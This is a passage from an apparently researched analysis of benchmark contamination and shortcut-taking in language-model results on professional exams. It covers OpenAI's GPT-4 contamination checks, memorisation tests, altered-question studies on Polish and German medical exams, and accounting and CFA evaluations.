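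The LSAT figures therefore can't establish that contamination was harmless. Suppose GPT-4 would have got 50% of the matched questions right without help from memory, and memory raised this to 64%. Removing those questions would still have increased its score. OpenAI's comparison works only if the matched and unmatched questions are equally hard.

The doctors' practice questions from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program give better evidence because there are many more of them. GPT-4 got 73% of the 200 matched questions right and 75% of the other 880. If we again assume that the two groups were equally hard, chance could hide a benefit from memory of about five percentage points, but probably not much more.

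OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam. Its detailed table lists 400 questions, but 400 is the number of points. The exam has 208 questions, counting the essays and practical tasks, so the table doesn't show how many bar questions OpenAI searched for.

### What the search could miss

OpenAI acknowledged several gaps in its search of the training data. The search could miss a match if the wording differed slightly from the exam's. It used the text of each question but ignored the answer and sometimes the answer options, so it couldn't distinguish a web page that had only the question from one that also had the solution. OpenAI also didn't check the much smaller dataset it used after the main stage of training to adjust the model's behaviour with human feedback, because it thought exam questions were unlikely to be there.

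Sampling only three short strings can also miss copied text. Suppose a question has 1,000 characters and a training document contains an unbroken run of 300 of them. A 50-character string can start at 951 places in the question, but only 251 of those place it entirely inside the copied run.

chance that one string matches = 251 ÷ 951 ≈ 26%

chance that at least one of three matches = 1 − (700 ÷ 951)³ ≈ 60%

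The search would therefore miss this question about four times in ten. The same arithmetic gives very different chances for other kinds of copy.

| What the training data contains | Chance that the search finds it |
|---|---|
| The whole question, word for word | 100% |
| The whole question, with a six-character name or number changed every 100 characters | about 85% |
| One unbroken run of 300 characters | about 60% |
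| Six separate runs of 50 characters | about 2% |
| The whole question, completely reworded | 0% |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's method "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argued that it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. This criticism is too harsh for a long exam question, as the second row of the table shows, but they were right that the method is easy to defeat. A student's summary of a question, posted from memory, could give away the answer without sharing any 50-character string with the original. They suggested comparing texts by meaning instead, but admitted that there is no objective point at which two questions become too similar.

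### Coding problems before and after the cutoff

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For GPT-4 this was September 2021. AI Snake Oil describes a test by Horace He on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent easy ones.

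Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The two don't say how many problems they tried, but contest problems are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the exact contest, although it had no internet access.

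This didn't affect OpenAI's own Codeforces result, which used recent problems and put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile. But it shows how misleading a test on old questions can be, since GPT-4 solved all of the old easy problems and none of the recent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to divide the other exams by date. They thought the bar exam might be free of contamination because OpenAI had brought in outside collaborators, which suggested a fresh exam, but the collaborators used published questions. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the written questions, which date from ten months after its training cutoff. For the multiple-choice half, the only check is OpenAI's search for contamination.

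### Asking the model to finish the question

Outsiders can't search GPT-4's training data, but they can test whether the model reproduces a question from memory. Nori and colleagues developed a method for this called MELD ("memorization effects Levenshtein detector"). The tester gives the model the first half of a question, has it generate the rest and compares the result with the real second half. The comparison uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Turning "ileum" into "ilium", for example, takes one change.

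GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension dataset, almost perfectly 17% of the time. On the two sets of USMLE practice questions, its output never reached 50% overlap with the original text.

A near-perfect match is strong evidence that a model has memorised a question, because it is very unlikely to produce the same long text by chance, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. A model may have memorised which answer goes with a case without memorising the wording, or its developers may have trained it not to recite text. Nori and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may still have seen the questions.

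They also argue that both sets of questions were behind a paywall. That seems right for the self-assessments, but the sample exam is free online. A better argument is that the sample exam came out in June 2022, after GPT-4's training cutoff, so its questions were new to the model unless some had appeared in earlier sample sets.

*MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied MELD to newer models and public medical datasets. OpenAI's models typically wrote text that was only 20% to 25% similar to the real second half of a question. Several open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, came much closer on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, and reproduced some questions with over 95% of the characters correct. But when Shao and colleagues reviewed high matches in two other datasets by hand, they attributed some of the matches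 to standard medical terms that any competent model would use. A moderately high similarity therefore doesn't always mean that a model had already seen the question.

### Rebuilding the question from its answers

*From Small to Large* reports a harder test, in which twelve models were given only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. The two strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the 2,576 questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%. Another language model judged whether each attempt matched the original. In a check with known answers, this judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatches.

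A model can sometimes rebuild a question from its answer options by reasoning. One USMLE sample question includes the options "inhibition of calcitonin production" and "increased synthesis of 25-hydroxycholecalciferol", and a doctor who saw only those might well guess that the question concerns calcium in the blood. The models that rebuilt the most questions also answered best, which would be expected whether they had memorized the questions or were more capable in general.

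On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could rebuild. Some of this gap probably exists because easier questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild by guessing. Even if the whole gap came from memory, removing it would lower the strongest models' overall scores by only about two points, because it applies to about a quarter of the questions. Every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not rebuild, so it is hard to argue that recitation accounts for most of the score, although memory could have helped on those questions too.

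### Searching open training data

Some organisations publish the text on which they train models, and anyone can search it. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gallifant and colleagues searched one such collection, Dolma, for runs of eight consecutive words from MedQA's test questions and detected 99.21% of the questions.

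MedQA is public, so a high figure is no surprise, but 99% may overstate how many complete questions Dolma contains, depending on how much of each question had to match. The eight-word phrase "comes to the emergency department because of a" could appear in thousands of unrelated case descriptions. Other developers may also have used different text or filtered out test questions. The result is a good reason to distrust MedQA scores in general, but it can't establish that any particular model memorised the answers.

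### Comparing old exams with new ones

If models do well because they have memorised old exam papers, they should do worse on newer ones, which have had less time to spread online. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 168 open models on Chinese medical licensing exams from 2017–2020 and 2021–2024. Most models (157) scored higher on the newer exams, and the average across all 168 rose from 39.6% to 46.9%.

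If the models had memorised the questions, they should have scored higher on the older exams. They scored higher on the newer ones, but those may simply have been easier. The date separating the two groups was also not based on when each model's training ended, and some of the models are recent enough to have seen questions from both periods. Bi and colleagues say that this is not a contamination test. They write in their methods that the questions come from public practice materials and archives, but in their discussion that most of them have not circulated widely.

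Comparing older models with newer ones on the same questions is even less reliable, because newer models are both more likely to have seen the questions and better at answering them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with two collections of results. In the first, nine of eleven tests had no model old enough for a clean comparison. In the second, seeing one of the tests appeared to help or hurt depending on how they averaged the same data.

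### The German licensing exams

The most thorough study of an exam whose questions aren't openly published comes from Germany. Cirkel and colleagues worked with IMPP, the institute that holds the rights to the country's medical licensing exams, and obtained every question from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024. Half were the first exam, which students take after their second year, and half were the second, which they take after their fifth.

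IMPP also supplied the share of students who answered each question correctly, based on 119,878 sittings, and identified the questions it had withdrawn after the exams because of faults. Excluding those left 7,485 questions and avoids most of the problems that affect MedQA's answer key.

In February and March 2026, Cirkel and colleagues put each question once to thirteen models, eight of which could also read images. They wrote the prompts in German, included no worked examples and allowed no web search or voting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 99.3% on the first exam and 98.4% on the second. The table separates text questions from those with images for some models.

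| | First exam, text | First exam, images | Second exam, text | Second exam, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 92.1% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 82.5% | 98.2% | 90.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.8% | 84.0% | 95.8% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 46.2% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Students (average) | 71.2% | 64.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% |

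Nearly every model's score fell more from text questions to image questions than the students' scores did. The exception was Gemini on the first exam, which fell 2.3 points while students fell 6.9. Gemini made only about 12 mistakes on 3,227 text questions and 14 on 520 image questions. Cirkel and colleagues also compare error rates, and by that measure even Gemini did badly, with a rate about seven times as high on image questions, but the ratio sounds worse than it is because both rates were low.

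The losses on images are also weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers could produce them from the text of the questions, without the images.

### Did the models know the German questions?

German medical students can study these questions on commercial platforms, which reproduce them for paying subscribers under licence from IMPP. Earlier researchers took their test questions from such platforms. Cirkel and colleagues accept that parts of the questions may have reached the open web through students' notes, so they checked for contamination in two ways.

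First, they checked whether scores dropped after the training cutoff. Three of the open models have reported cutoffs between the spring 2024 exams (March and April) and the autumn exams (October). If these models had memorised the spring questions, they should have done worse in the autumn. They did do worse on the second exam's text questions, but so did models whose training ended well after the autumn exams.

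| Model | Reported training cutoff | Change from spring to autumn 2024, second exam |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | June 2024 | −1.0 points |
| gpt-oss 120B | June 2024 | −3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −2.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | −2.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | −2.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −3.8 points |

The autumn exam was therefore probably a little harder for all of them. On the first exam, scores barely changed.

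The design is sound, but it can detect only large effects. For Gemma 3, the 95% confidence interval on the second exam runs from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 4.0. The test also assumes that the spring questions reached the web within a few months. If they took a year to spread, none of the three models would have seen either exam, and there would be no drop to find. The test can't be applied to the highest scores because Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude have training cutoffs after the last exam in the study.

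Second, Cirkel and colleagues checked whether models did better on older exams, whose questions have had more time to spread. Some did slightly better and others slightly worse, with no pattern by type of model or training cutoff. This check could detect questions that leaked slowly, but the best models scored so close to 100% on every exam that there was little room for a trend.

### What is hard for people and for models

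Cirkel and colleagues also compared how difficult the questions on the German exams were for students and for models, and report a correlation of 0.32 on the first exam and 0.33 on the second. They call this moderate, but it is too weak for students' results on a question to help much in predicting whether models will miss it. The correlation is low partly because most models got most questions right, which leaves few differences in difficulty to compare.

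The first exam had 128 text questions that 30% of students or fewer answered correctly. On average, 22% of students got them right, hardly better than guessing among five options, yet GPT-5.4 got 127 right. There were also 93 text questions that at least two of the leading models missed, and on average 56% of students got those right. Only 12 questions were in both groups.

A model could score almost perfectly on questions that most students get wrong either because it had memorised the answers or because it has a very good memory for medical facts. Cirkel and colleagues asked five of the models to describe samples of the questions that were hard only for students and of those that were hard only for models, without telling them how they had chosen the questions. In the second exam's samples, the questions that were hard only for students mostly required recognising a specific disease pattern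 or recalling a particular test or drug. Those that were hard only for models more often asked what to do next in a given situation, sometimes with a legal or ethical side. This favours broad factual knowledge as the explanation, but the samples had only ten questions each, and no person has checked the models' descriptions.

### Inflated scores and stable rankings

Xiao and Cheng measured how much contamination can add to a score, using other researchers' published results on four general tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Some of those results came from copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model, that had been further trained on the test questions. Xiao and Cheng compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on reworded versions. They also subtracted the same difference for a clean model, one not trained on the questions, because rewording can make questions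 harder for any model. On one test, even clean models lost about 21 points when the questions were reworded.

After this adjustment, the copies trained on the leaked questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, while copies trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. However, the method failed to detect models that had trained on the reworded versions.

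Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 publicly released models. Ranking them by the reworded questions instead of the originals produced nearly the same order. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. They conclude that contamination raises the models' scores by similar amounts and so rarely changes their order. The evidence is much stronger for the stable order than for the similar increases, because the clearest inflation was in the deliberately contaminated copies, and the typical public model showed no more inflation than the clean comparison model.

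The models were also fairly old, and none of the four tests was a licensing exam. More importantly, a stable ranking of models does not show whether any of them deserved to pass. A pass mark is fixed, and a percentile compares the model with people who had not seen the questions before. If contamination added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but some models would pass only because of the added points.

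How much memorized questions matter depends on how far a score was above the pass mark. GPT-4 scored 140 on the written half of the bar exam, so it needed 130 on the multiple-choice half, or roughly 58% correct, to reach 270, the most common pass mark. It got nearly 76% correct. To overturn the pass, about 35 of its correct answers would have to have come from memory. Deliberate training on the test questions has close to that large an effect, and OpenAI's search could have missed leaks on that scale only if nearly all the copies were reworded or fragmentary. GPT-4's percentile rank is less secure, because five percentage points from memory would account for about nine percentile points among first-time takers. ChatGPT's 63% on Step 1 of the medical exam was so close to the approximate pass mark that four percentage points from memory would be enough to account for the pass.

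## Do high scores survive when the questions are changed?

Even on a question it has never seen, a model can sometimes pick the right letter without the knowledge the examiners want to test. The simplest way is to eliminate wrong options. According to *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult* (2026), the easiest questions on the PANCE, the American certifying exam for physician assistants, have wrong options that a reader can rule out on a first reading, for example because they concern a different organ. The wording can also give the answer away, since examiners tend to word correct options more precisely than wrong ones. Some models also tend to pick certain letters regardless of the options' content.

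Human candidates also eliminate options and look for cues. These shortcuts make a model's score misleading if the model relies on them more than people do, or if readers assume the score shows how well it would answer without options. Researchers have changed the questions to try to find out how much models rely on these shortcuts.

### Four changes to the Polish exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including about 6,300 in English that have Polish counterparts. They changed 26,077 of the questions in one of four ways and tested 21 models, but left out the flagship GPT and Claude models because of the cost.

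Each question received only one change, depending on its form. One of the questions, about six-month-old babies, can be adapted to show all four.

| Version | What the candidate sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A: supports itself on straight arms. B: passes a toy from hand to hand. C: drops things on purpose. D: A and B are correct. E: A, B and C are correct. | D |
| Remove combined options | Only A, B and C, with an instruction to choose all that are correct | A and B |
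| Select all true statements | The same activities as a numbered list, without options such as "1 and 2" | 1 and 2 |
| Replace the right answer | The numbered list with the options "1 and 3", "2 and 3", "all three", "3 only" and "none of the answers is correct" | None of the answers is correct |
| Answer freely | The question alone, with no activities listed | Supports itself on straight arms and passes toys from hand to hand |

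In the original question, someone who knows that babies pass toys but don't yet drop things on purpose has only B and D left, and may guess D because the examiner included it. Without the combined options, the candidate has to judge each activity separately. In the version with "none of the answers is correct", a candidate who knows the answer looks for "1 and 2", doesn't find it and has to reject the other options. The free-answer version is a poor question because "rolls over" would be a sensible reply but doesn't match the key. Lasik and colleagues tried to use free answers only for questions that make sense without options.

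The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 percentage points lower on the English exams and 31 lower on the Polish ones. These figures combine three of the changes and leave out the free answers, for which the paper gives no matching multiple-choice scores. The table shows how Qwen and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B scored on the LEK, the exam that Polish medical graduates take to qualify.

| Change | Qwen, original | Qwen, changed | Llama, original | Llama, changed |
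|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select all true statements | 84% | 63% | 74% | 50% |
| Remove combined options | 83% | 55% | 72% | 57% |
| Replace the right answer | 88% | 53% | 78% | 13% |
| Answer freely | not given | 68% | not given | 61% |

### The letter in the example

Lasik and colleagues also found a problem with the prompt in an earlier study of the Polish exams. The prompt ended with an example reply, "Correct answer is B", and their analysis suggested that models were more likely to choose the letter in the example. They removed the example and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. On the original questions, 18 of the 21 models then scored higher, and two of the Polish models changed places in the ranking.

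But a preference for B can't explain the largest gains. With the old prompt, Meditron3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B scored between 1% and 3% on the English exams, while a model that always answered B would get about 20%. The software probably couldn't read most of their answers, as happened with Llama 3 8B on the bar exam questions. The best model scored about the same with both prompts, 75.8% with the old one and 75.1% with the new one.

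### Why some changes make the question harder for everyone

Another of the Polish questions lists three statements about chemotherapy, of which 1 and 2 are true. The options are "1 and 2", "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". Only the correct option includes statement 1 and leaves out statement 3, so a candidate who judges those two correctly never needs to think about statement 2. Once the options are gone, the candidate has to judge all three correctly. For someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting the mark changes as follows:

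original question = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

changed question = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

For someone who is right 80% of the time, the expected score falls from 64% to 51%. A person with the same knowledge as before would lose these marks just as a model would, so some of Qwen's 21-point fall on questions of this type must come from stricter marking. The stricter score may be the better measure of knowledge, because the original marking gives full marks for partial knowledge, but the fall alone can't show that models use shortcuts that people don't.

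### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had already replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Fall in points |
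|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The paper's text attributes three of these drops in score to the wrong models, but the counts in its table support the figures here. Bedi told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that a set of 68 questions from one exam "isn't the full picture".

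Replacing the best option with "none" changes the task, though Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same, so a model that really reasons should score the same on both versions. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and when the best option is removed, another becomes the best of those left. This may be why the clinician couldn't confirm "none" for 32 of the 100 questions. Lasik and colleagues describe no such check, and they selected questions by searching for patterns in the text, so some of their replaced answers may be wrong too.

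The Polish results also suggest that this test partly measures how readily a model chooses "none". Llama scored 13% on the LEK, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five options at random, so it must have been avoiding "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33% on the original Polish LEK questions to 61% once "none" was always right, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a bias towards that option. A model that always chose "none" would score 100%. A fairer test would also include questions where "none" is offered but wrong, and neither paper describes doing this.

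Both studies tested Llama, and its results show how much the set-up matters. It scored similarly on the original questions, with 81% on Bedi and colleagues' set and 83% on the English version of the LEK. When the right answer was replaced, it scored 43% in the first test and 14% in the second. Bedi and colleagues let it reason in writing and checked the questions, whereas Lasik and colleagues mostly restricted models to giving only the answer. The two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also had the smallest drops in Bedi and colleagues' test. The Polish figures may therefore understate how well a model like Qwen can do when allowed to reason in writing.

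Memorised answers could also explain part of the fall, because a model can't choose the option it has memorised once that option has been replaced. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for 194 questions from the 2023 LEK and found the correct answer on the top page for 36. For the exam that qualifies specialists, they found no page with both question and answer. Qwen's score fell by 35 points on each exam when the right answer was replaced, so leaked answers don't seem to be the main cause.

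Avoiding the answer "none" is still a weakness. A doctor who asks a model to choose between two unsuitable drugs needs to hear that neither is suitable. But Bedi and colleagues also conclude that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinical settings, without testing how far doctors' accuracy would fall on the same questions.

### Taking the options away

Requiring free-text answers stops models from eliminating options or favoring certain answer letters, but someone has to mark the answers. Lasik and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge and checked its marks against those of medical experts. Of 743 usable answers from four models, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270. They gave the same verdict on about 84% of the answers, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.65.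 On a shared set of answers, the experts' agreement with one another was much higher, at 0.92, after Lasik and colleagues excluded one expert whose marks differed from the rest.

A senior physician reviewed cases where one expert disagreed with a panel of AI judges. The judges tended to accept answers that contained the expected information but got an unnecessary detail wrong, and they usually overlooked nonexistent medical terms. They were too strict when an answer addressed a different but valid reading of the question. Overall, the panel was more generous than the experts, so Qwen's 68% on the LEK may be slightly too high.

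In the newest results, from September 2026, *From Small to Large* tested twelve models on medical questions with and without answer options. Their average score fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without options, still fell from about 90% to about 66%, so the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. Near-perfect scores on the German licensing exams don't show otherwise, because those questions also had options.

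However, the study removed the options from every question, including ones that may need them. A physician who reviewed samples from public medical datasets for *Medmarks* found a question that read only "Concentration of tropicamide", followed by four numbers. Tropicamide is an eye drop, and the physician objected that its concentration "can be anything". Without the four numbers, even an eye specialist could only guess the intended answer. Removing the options from questions like this lowers the score without showing that the model relied on a shortcut.

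The comparison between models is more informative, because they all answered the same flawed questions. Larger models led smaller ones from the same provider by 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without. The gap grew for all six providers, apparently because the options had helped the smaller models more. Scores fell the most for two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, which lost 40 and 38 points.

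The drop in score when answer options are removed also changes as models improve. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 twice on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 88% with options and 68% without in the first round, then 94% and 82% in the second, so the drop shrank from 20 percentage points to 12.

### Questions that nobody should be able to answer

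A lower score on changed questions may only mean that the new questions are harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing information needed to answer the original questions. A model that has not seen the questions before should then score no better than chance, so a high score suggests that it has.

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded this into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions, which the researchers also had translated into French. The models tested had not seen the textbooks, yet they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

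Griot and colleagues then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It still scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when the questions were included. Cues in the options were therefore enough to produce about half of its advantage over guessing. Its written reasoning included the claim that highly specific answers are often right when the others are generic. It also applied knowledge of real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, which is a reasonable way to guess but isn't evidence of knowing the answer.

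This is strong evidence that models can use shortcuts, but it may exaggerate how much shortcuts help them on real exams. Language models wrote the questions, and other models may find the same invented details plausible. *Shared Imagination* (2024) tested this by having models answer one another's questions about made-up concepts, and concluded that "LLMs Hallucinate Alike". The physicians may have scored lower partly because they don't invent details the way models do. Human examiners would also leave different cues in their questions than GPT-4 Turbo does.

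GPT-4 did far better than chance on USMLE practice questions whose images it couldn't see, but the patient's history was sometimes enough to suggest the answer. To find out how much of that score was legitimate, doctors would have to answer the same questions without the images.

Microsoft researchers swapped images instead of removing them, and accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025). If a new image points to a different answer, a model that relies on the image should change its answer. The drop suggests that models often didn't do this, although a doctor might also struggle if the new image contradicted the written description.

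### What a human control group would add

Griot and colleagues tested people on their unusual questions, but only two. Lasik and colleagues and Bedi and colleagues compared each model only with itself, and *From Small to Large* has human scores only for the multiple-choice versions. Without human scores on the changed questions, nobody can tell how much of a drop in a model's score comes from its reliance on shortcuts and how much from the new task being harder.

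Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 general-knowledge and professional questions to describe key terms indirectly instead of naming them. Six models lost 7 points on average and nearly 20 on law, while GPT-4o lost nothing. The rewording may have made the questions harder, since people also find indirect descriptions harder to follow, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had rewritten. The evidence is also weak because each subject had only about 17 questions. In addition, one of the paper's tables puts the average fall at 7.0 points and another at 11.5.

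A controlled test would randomly give each candidate either the original or the changed version of each question, since anyone who had seen one would have an advantage on the other. The researchers would then subtract the drop in human scores from the drop in the model's score. Qwen fell from 88% to 53%, a loss of 35 points, on LEK questions with the right answer replaced. If people who scored 88% on the originals got 80% on the changed versions, 27 of those points would be specific to the model. If they got 60%, only 7 would be. The candidates need to score about as well as the model on the originals, because weaker candidates have fewer marks to lose. Such candidates should be easy to find in Poland, where most people taking the LEK aim for about 90% because their rank decides which specialty they can enter.

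Exam boards are well placed to run such a test. The MBE, part of the American bar exam, already includes 25 unscored trial questions. If some of these were changed versions of old questions, thousands of well-prepared people would answer them under real exam conditions.

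## Did claims for other professions show the same weaknesses?

Researchers have also tested language models on exams for accountants, investment analysts and nuclear reactor operators. In the US, certified public accountants (CPAs) and reactor operators need a licence, but the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter is a voluntary credential. American finance also has licensing exams, such as the Series 7 and Series 65. Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet* describes a study that used questions from these exams.

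### Accounting: better models, examples and tools

In 2023 the CPA exam had four sections, which combined multiple-choice questions with tasks such as working out a client's taxable income. That January, Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on two sets of questions in *GPT as Knowledge Worker*. Two of the four authors had just published the GPT-3.5 bar exam study. The model got 14.4% right on an official sample of the tax and business law section, where most questions required a calculation, and 57.6% on 208 multiple-choice questions that the authors wrote and that needed no arithmetic.

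The 57.6% was the best of 180 runs, which averaged 55.1%. Picking the best run added only about five correct answers, and the choice of questions mattered far more. Bommarito and colleagues concluded that the model was near the level of human candidates on their own questions, but they had no human scores to compare it with. They cited the real exam's failure rate of about half, which doesn't show how many of these questions a typical candidate would get right.

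Financial Planning's *We had ChatGPT take the CPA exam* reported in April that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, failed all four sections of a practice CPA exam. In *Is it All Hype?*, Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2023) then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on practice questions for the CPA and for the qualifications for management accountants, internal auditors and enrolled agents (who represent taxpayers).

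| Set-up | Average score | Qualifications passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.1% | None |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | Internal auditor |
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples | 76.2% | Internal auditor, management accountant |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning, a calculator and web search | 85.1% | All four |

GPT-4 therefore passed the CPA questions only with the tools. CPA candidates also get a calculator, but they can't search the web. Some of the enrolled agent questions were available online, so a search might have returned the questions themselves. Eulerich and colleagues credit much of the last gain to the calculator, but they added everything in the last row at once, so the results don't show how much the search contributed.

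They also left out questions with images and all the longer tasks. Even so, Bloomberg Law's headline, *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It's Not Yet an Accountant* (2023), presented the result as a pass on the real exam. NYSSCPA's headline, *Latest Version of ChatGPT Passed a Practice CPA Exam*, was more accurate. The NYSSCPA article gives GPT-4's scores on the four CPA sections as 78% to 91.5%. The official pass mark of 75 is a scaled score, so it is only roughly equivalent to 75% correct on practice questions.

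One accounting study did have a proper human comparison. *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot*, by Wood, Lawson, Street and more than 300 co-authors, compared ChatGPT with students on 28,085 questions from 186 institutions. ChatGPT scored around 50% on exams where students averaged more than 75%. The result soon became outdated, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the day before the journal accepted the paper.

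GPT-4 didn't do well on every country's accounting exam either. It scored only 44% on the Chinese equivalent of the CPA exam, according to AB magazine's *AI and the audit challenge*.

### Finance: an unofficial pass mark

The CFA exam has three levels. Level I has 180 separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has 88 based on case studies, and Level III combines multiple choice with written answers. The exams are hard for people too. CFA Institute (2025), which runs the programme, reports that 44% of Level II candidates passed in August 2025.

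*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on mock CFA exams for Levels I and II. A 2024 study by Mahfouz and colleagues added GPT-4o and Level III. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran the older models and tested six newer ones. The table shows results for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

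| Study | Model | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | ChatGPT | 58.0% | 47.2% | not tested |
| Callanan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74.0% | 61.4% | not tested |
| Mahfouz and colleagues | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 67.8% |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 86.2% |

Whether these scores are passes depends on the pass mark, which CFA Institute has not published as a percentage. Callanan and colleagues estimated it, largely from what candidates had reported on Reddit. They required 70% overall and 60% in every topic for Level I, and 60% overall and 50% in every topic for Level II, but they applied this rule loosely. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 57.4% on Level II and fell below 50% in three of the ten topics. It clearly failed both requirements,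 but they recorded the result as "unclear".

Patel and colleagues used the same marks two years later. For Level III they used 63%, an estimate from 300Hours, an exam-preparation website. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) cites the same website but gives the Level III pass mark as 63% in one place and 65% in another. One of the paper's 23 models, Palmyra-fin, scored 63.4%, which is a pass only under the lower figure.

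The official pass mark exists only on CFA Institute's own scale. According to the institute's *Understanding your exam results*, candidates since February 2025 have received a scaled score to compare with the minimum passing score. Careers360 lists the minimums as 1600, 2600 and 3600 for the three levels. Nobody outside the institute can convert a percentage on a mock exam to that scale.

The uncertainty matters for GPT-4's 2023 Level II result, which was at most 1.4 points above the estimated mark. It hardly matters for the six newest models, which all scored at least 85% on the first two levels.

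Mock exams also differ a good deal. GPT-4o scored 73.9% on one set of Level II questions but 59.55%, just below the estimated pass mark, on another set in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025). *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) compares GPT-4o's 85% on a free online mock exam with GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on Callanan and colleagues' questions, and presents the difference as progress without accounting for differences between the exams.

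### Who marked the Level III essays?

Callanan and colleagues skipped Level III because expert graders were too expensive. Shetty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the essays, but they also had a certified Level III grader mark 989 answers, 43 from each model, as a check that most such studies lack.

The human grader gave 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 on average, and the two gave exactly the same mark about 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 marked its own essays 14 points lower than the human did, the largest gap for any model, so it didn't favour them. Shetty and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was harsh partly because their prompt told it to be strict. The study had only one human grader, so it can't show how much qualified graders would disagree with each other.

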